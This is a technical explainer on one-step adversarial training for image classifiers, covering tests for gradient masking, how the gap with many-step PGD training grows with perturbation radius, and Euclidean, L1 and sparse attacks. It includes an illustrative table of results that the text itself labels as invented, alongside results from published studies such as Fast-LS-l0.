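To show that one attack step is nearly enough because the loss surface is smooth, a researcher has to show that no stronger attack does much better and that this is because the loss is nearly linear. The tests that can quickly disprove the claim are listed first below.

1. **Fix the comparison.** Choose the radius, the largest gap that still counts as "nearly enough", and at least 1,000 images that played no part in training or in selecting the network. One of Pan's collapsed networks still looked robust on its validation images. Keep the result for every image.
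2. **Run FGSM at the full radius, then PGD with more and more steps.** Continue until accuracy levels off, then add restarts. If PGD does much better, the claim is false. This alone does not show masking, since Pan saw gaps of 15 points in healthy training runs.
3. **Check that the attack works.** Replace its gradient with random noise, then restore the real gradient and raise the radius until there is no limit. If the real gradient does no better than noise, or accuracy does not fall to zero, improve the attack before drawing any conclusion.
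4. **Change the loss for both kinds of attack.** Take one step towards each wrong class, then many steps towards each.
5. **Avoid the network's own gradient.** Use Square Attack and perturbations built on similar networks, and list the images that only these attacks break.
6. **Design an attack for the defence.** Use a substitute gradient for any step that processes the image. If the defence makes random choices, average the gradient over many draws.
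7. **Compare the linear forecast with the actual loss.** For each image, take the most damaging perturbation from any of the attacks and compare the rise in loss that the clean image's gradient predicts with the actual rise. The difference is a lower bound on the linearisation error γ, and unlike a fresh search for γ it cannot overlook an adversarial example that the tester has already found. Do the same for the logit margin, because cross-entropy can bend even when the logits are linear.

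The numbers below are invented to show how three networks might perform. Every row except the last gives accuracy. The tester decided in advance that a gap of up to three points counts as "nearly enough".

| Test (invented results) | Smooth | Masked | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| FGSM | 52% | 78% | 50% |
| PGD, 100 steps and 10 restarts | 51% | 77% | 48% |
| The same PGD attack with a random gradient | 83% | 79% | 81% |
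| PGD with no limit | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| One step towards each wrong class | 49% | 60% | 46% |
| Many steps towards each wrong class | 48% | 9% | 42% |
| Perturbations from another network | 66% | 50% | 63% |
| Square Attack | 56% | 31% | 51% |
| All attacks together | 47% | 7% | 40% |
| Average rise in loss, predicted and actual | 1.1 and 1.2 | 0.02 and 4.1 | 0.9 and 1.6 |

FGSM and PGD alone would not separate these networks, because the gap between the two attacks is one point on two of the networks and two points on the third. On the smooth network, single steps towards each class come within two points of all the attacks combined, and the linear forecast explains most of the rise in loss. These results support both parts of the claim.

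The masked network fails almost all the other tests. A random gradient works nearly as well as the real one for attacking it, attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images, and both Square Attack and transferred perturbations reduce its accuracy far more than PGD does. The gap between FGSM and PGD is small because both attacks fail.

For the ambiguous network, accuracy under the best one-step attack is six points higher than under all attacks combined, so one step falls short of the tester's standard. The real gradient is clearly useful, but the forecast explains only a little over half of the rise in loss. The cause could be ordinary curvature, which a many-step attack can follow, or gradient masking that hides some adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks.

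To find out why PGD failed on images that Square Attack broke, the tester could run PGD from several points on the line between each clean image and its adversarial example. If PGD succeeds only from points close to the adversarial example, even with more steps, gradient masking probably caused the failure. If PGD also succeeds from near the clean image when given more steps or restarts, the earlier attack used too few.

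## Does the answer change with the size and type of perturbation?

Yes, one-step training falls further behind many-step training as the perturbation radius grows. Against attacks that change only a few pixels, plain one-step training fails completely. Perturbations bounded in Euclidean or L1 norm seem to cause less trouble, but researchers usually test them at small radii.

### Larger radii

De Jorge and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks at a range of radii and attacked each one at its training radius, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The table shows robust accuracy, averaged over three runs. N-FGSM adds strong noise before its one-step attack, and GradAlign penalises changes in the gradient's direction.

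| Dataset and radius | N-FGSM | GradAlign | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 10 steps | 10-step PGD minus N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.43% | 79.16% | 79.55% | 79.47% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.12% | 48.14% | 49.58% | 51.33% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 36.43% | 34.51% | 38.13% | 39.93% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.67% | 26.64% | 9.60% | 32.22% | 4.6 |
| SVHN, 2/255 | 86.44% | 86.43% | 86.72% | 86.94% | 0.5 |
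| SVHN, 6/255 | 58.42% | 57.34% | 60.53% | 63.90% | 5.5 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 45.63% | 43.85% | 20.68% | 53.95% | 8.3 |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 26.13% | 23.62% | 0.02% | 37.65% | 11.5 |

At 2/255 the training method hardly matters. At 12/255 on SVHN, N-FGSM reaches only 69% of the robust accuracy of ten-step training. On CIFAR-100 the gap stays at about two points from 8/255 to 16/255, but robust accuracy falls by almost half over that range, so the gap grows in relative terms.

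Every network was evaluated with the same strong test, so these gaps show how well a one-step attack replaces a many-step one in training. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that a larger radius gives the attacker more perturbations to search, and that PGD searches them more thoroughly. But a larger radius would not weaken a one-step attack if the loss were linear, so the linearisation error, which grows with the radius, must also contribute to these gaps.

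The radius at which plain FGSM training collapses depends on the dataset and architecture. In the same experiments, it collapsed at 4/255 on SVHN and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. With a different architecture, VGG-16, it kept 44.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and collapsed at 10/255. On ImageNet, FGSM and N-FGSM training both scored about 38% at 2/255, but at 6/255 FGSM scored 0.08% and N-FGSM 17.12%.

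A second step raises this threshold but does not remove it. Two-step PGD training was slightly more robust than N-FGSM on both datasets until it collapsed. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy then averaged 22.89% at 14/255 (standard deviation 15.26 points) and 9.60% at 16/255 (standard deviation 13.37 points). These figures are consistent with one of three runs collapsing at 14/255 and two of three at 16/255. On SVHN, the same problem began at 8/255.

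N-FGSM remained stable on CIFAR-10 even at 24/255, though at that radius the network correctly classified only 40.16% of clean images and 15.3% of attacked ones. At some large radii it needed new settings, such as noise of up to three times the radius on SVHN at 12/255. GradAlign was harder to adjust. With a Wide-ResNet on SVHN, de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for it at 6/255 or above, and some runs produced a network that gave nearly every image the same label.

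The ImageNet results of Qin and colleagues also depend on the radius. Their linearity penalty, LLR, beat adversarial training at 4/255 but not at 16/255, where LLR scored 6.1% and adversarial training 6.3%. On a quadratic surface, the linearisation error would be sixteen times as large at the second radius, leaving the penalty much more curvature to remove. However, the rival networks also changed, because Qin and colleagues trained their own for the 4/255 comparison and used published ones at 16/255. Both methods also had little robustness left to compare at 16/255.

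### Euclidean and L1 limits

The sign step is best only under the max-norm limit. There, each pixel has its own allowance, so using all of it on one pixel takes nothing away from the others. Under a Euclidean or L1 limit the pixels share one budget, and the attacker has to decide where to spend it. If g is the gradient and the loss is linear, the largest possible rises are

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\|g\|_2, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon \max_i |g_i|$$

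The Euclidean limit adds up squared changes, so one large change uses more of the budget than several small ones with the same total. The best step is εg/‖g‖₂, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry. The L1 limit adds up the sizes of the changes, so a unit of change uses the same amount of the budget at every pixel. The best step uses the whole budget on the pixel with the largest gradient entry.

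Take the gradient (0.8, −0.1, 2.0) and a budget of 0.03 under each limit, ignoring the limits on pixel values:

| Limit | Best step | Predicted rise | Rise from a sign step scaled to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | (0.030, −0.030, 0.030) | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Euclidean | (0.011, −0.001, 0.028) | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| L1 | (0, 0, 0.030) | 0.060 | 0.029 |

In a real image, no pixel value can change by more than 1, so an L1 budget of 24, a common choice for CIFAR-10, has to be spread over at least 24 pixel values. The best linear step changes each value as much as possible, starting with the one that has the largest gradient, until the budget runs out.

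The earlier 2γ bound still holds for these steps, provided γ is the largest linearisation error within the new limit, because its proof needs only a step that maximises the linear forecast. Such a step can still be a poor choice for training. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, cite earlier work in which one-step L1 training collapsed because the network overfitted to perturbations concentrated on few pixels. The remedy was to calculate the L1 perturbation with Euclidean geometry instead of choosing individual coordinates.

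De Jorge and colleagues also found collapse under both the Euclidean and L1 limits, but mostly at radii well above the usual ones. The usual radii allow only small changes when spread evenly over an image. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 corresponds to changing every pixel value by 2.3/255, and an L1 radius of 24 corresponds to changing every value by 2/255. Plain FGSM training is also stable at 2/255 under the max norm, so the other norms may seem safe mainly because the perturbations are small.

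Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared one-step with seven-step adversarial training, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean ball. Their one-step attack starts at a random point in the ball, moves 1.5 times the radius along the gradient, and shrinks the perturbation if it lies outside the ball. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones, at a radius of 3.0. Spread evenly over all the entries of an image, these radii are about 4.6/255 and 2/255 per entry.

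They then attacked the networks at a range of radii with 20-step PGD and ten restarts. One-step training gave higher accuracy against small perturbations and seven-step training against large ones, so a test at a single radius could have favoured either method. One would expect this pattern if the weaker training attack acted like a smaller training radius, which usually reduces clean accuracy less and gives less protection against large perturbations.

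CIFAR-10 training on two GPUs took 2.9 hours with one step and 9.1 hours with seven. Goodwin and colleagues tested each network at its best epoch, so a collapse later in training would not have affected their results.

### Sparse attacks and the choice of pixels

A sparse attack has an L0 limit, meaning it may change only a few pixels but can change them to any value. In the main CIFAR-10 tests of Zhong and colleagues, the attacker could change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. They measured robust accuracy with Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines gradient-based and gradient-free attacks designed for this limit. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after adversarial training with a 20-step sparse attack and 0.0% after training with a one-step attack. With the TRADES loss, it was 61.7% and 31.0%, respectively.

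If the loss were linear, one step would be enough for a sparse attack too. The attacker would calculate how much each pixel could raise the loss and change the 20 that could raise it most. But a sparse attack can push a pixel across its whole range, while a max-norm attack at 8/255 moves it by at most about 3% of that range. The gradient describes only very small changes, so predictions based on it can be badly wrong for such a large one.

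A sparse attacker also needs the gradient to rank pixels correctly, as well as to have the right signs. Suppose the gradient predicts that changing pixel A will raise the loss by 0.5 and changing pixel B will raise it by 0.3, but the actual increases are 0.1 and 0.9. An attacker who can change only one pixel picks A and raises the loss by 0.1 instead of 0.9. A max-norm attacker changes both pixels anyway, so the wrong ranking does no harm as long as the signs are right.

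More steps can correct the ranking, but the attack cannot move gradually from one choice of pixels to another. If two perturbations change separate sets of 20 pixels, the perturbation halfway between them changes 40, which exceeds the limit. The attack has to swap some pixels for others, which is one reason good sparse attacks need many steps.

Zhong and colleagues found almost no overlap between the pixels chosen by their one-step attack and those chosen by Sparse-AutoAttack. They also scaled down the one-step perturbations on a collapsed network. After ordinary FGSM training collapses, a shorter step in the same direction often fools the network. But this network's accuracy was still 69.1% with a fifth of the perturbation, compared with 77.5% on clean images and 90.4% with the full perturbation. Sparse-AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, so most of the adversarial examples involved other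 pixels.

This explains why remedies that adjust the step size do not help. GradAlign also scored 0.0%. Letting the training attack change more pixels than the test attack made the two attacks choose more of the same pixels, but it lowered clean accuracy. When the training attack could change 120 pixels, the one-step network classified only 32.5% of clean images correctly and still had no robustness.

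### How rough is the sparse loss surface?

Zhong and colleagues argue that a rough loss surface makes the collapse worse, but most of their evidence concerns the loss as a function of the weights. They prove an upper bound on how far the gradient of the worst-case loss can jump when a change in the weights changes which perturbation is worst. The bound grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations. Under the usual perturbation limits for CIFAR-10 training, two sparse perturbations can be up to 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 6.9 for L1 perturbations, 3.5 for max-norm and 1.0 for Euclidean.

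Measurements by Zhong and colleagues support the view that the loss surface is rougher for sparse attacks. The largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian were higher for sparse attacks than for the other norms, even when the attacker could change only one pixel. The average distance between the weight gradients from one-step and many-step attacks was 15.8 for one-pixel attacks and between 0.00036 and 0.00091 for the other norms. They describe this difference as five orders of magnitude, but the figures give ratios of about 17,000 to 44,000, which is between four and five.

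The norm may not be responsible for all of this difference, because only the sparse network had collapsed. De Jorge and colleagues found that collapse under the max norm can increase input gradients by several orders of magnitude, and weight gradients may grow too. The theoretical limit does not explain the one-pixel result, since two one-pixel perturbations can be at most 2.4 apart, which is less than the max norm or L1 limits allow. A fairer test would compare networks that had all stayed robust.

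Many-step training can also collapse. Zhong and colleagues' 20-step training normally stops an attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Without this rule, the weight gradients were large and training collapsed.

### Smoothing sparse training

Zhong and colleagues smooth the weight surface by combining two changes to the training loss. They use a trade-off loss, which gives the clean image a weight of one quarter and the attacked image three quarters, and soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes. In self-adaptive training, these labels come from a running average of the network's own predictions. TRADES uses both ideas because it trains on clean images and uses the clean prediction as the target for the attacked one.

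They also adapted N-FGSM by adding random noise to as many as twice the number of pixels that the attack may change. The table gives accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack after one-step training:

| Training loss | Alone | With noise | With self-adaptive labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, attack on cross-entropy | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
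| TRADES, attack on the change in output | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Smoothness of the weight surface does not explain all these gains. The two versions of TRADES use the same training loss, and their weight Hessians had almost the same largest eigenvalue, but one version was 24.4 points more robust. Zhong and colleagues attribute this difference to better adversarial examples. Their proof that soft labels make the loss smoother also covers ordinary label smoothing, which scored 0.0%, so the network's own changing predictions must contribute something that a fixed amount of smoothing does not.

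Zhong and colleagues call the best combination Fast-LS-l0, and the next table compares it with 20-step training. Sparse-PGD is a gradient attack, and the table uses the stronger of its two versions for each network. Sparse-RS is a random search that uses no gradients.

| Training | Time | Clean | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 20 steps | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
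| TRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| TRADES, 20 steps, with noise and self-adaptive labels | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l0, one step | 50 min | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

With the same additions, 20-step training is only 2.5 points more robust than one-step training and takes more than six times as long. The gap varies between datasets. On CIFAR-100, where the attacker could change ten pixels, the better version of Fast-LS-l0 scored 52.3% and the best 20-step method scored 55.3%. On the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, where the attacker could change twelve, they scored 67.8% and 77.6%.

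The first row of the table also suggests gradient masking. Random search's success rate was 39 points higher than Sparse-PGD's, so Sparse-PGD missed adversarial examples on at least 39% of the images. The network may have learned to resist Sparse-PGD in particular, because it was trained against that attack. For Fast-LS-l0, which was also trained against Sparse-PGD, the difference was only 1.8 points, so its gradients seem to be a much better guide to which pixels matter.
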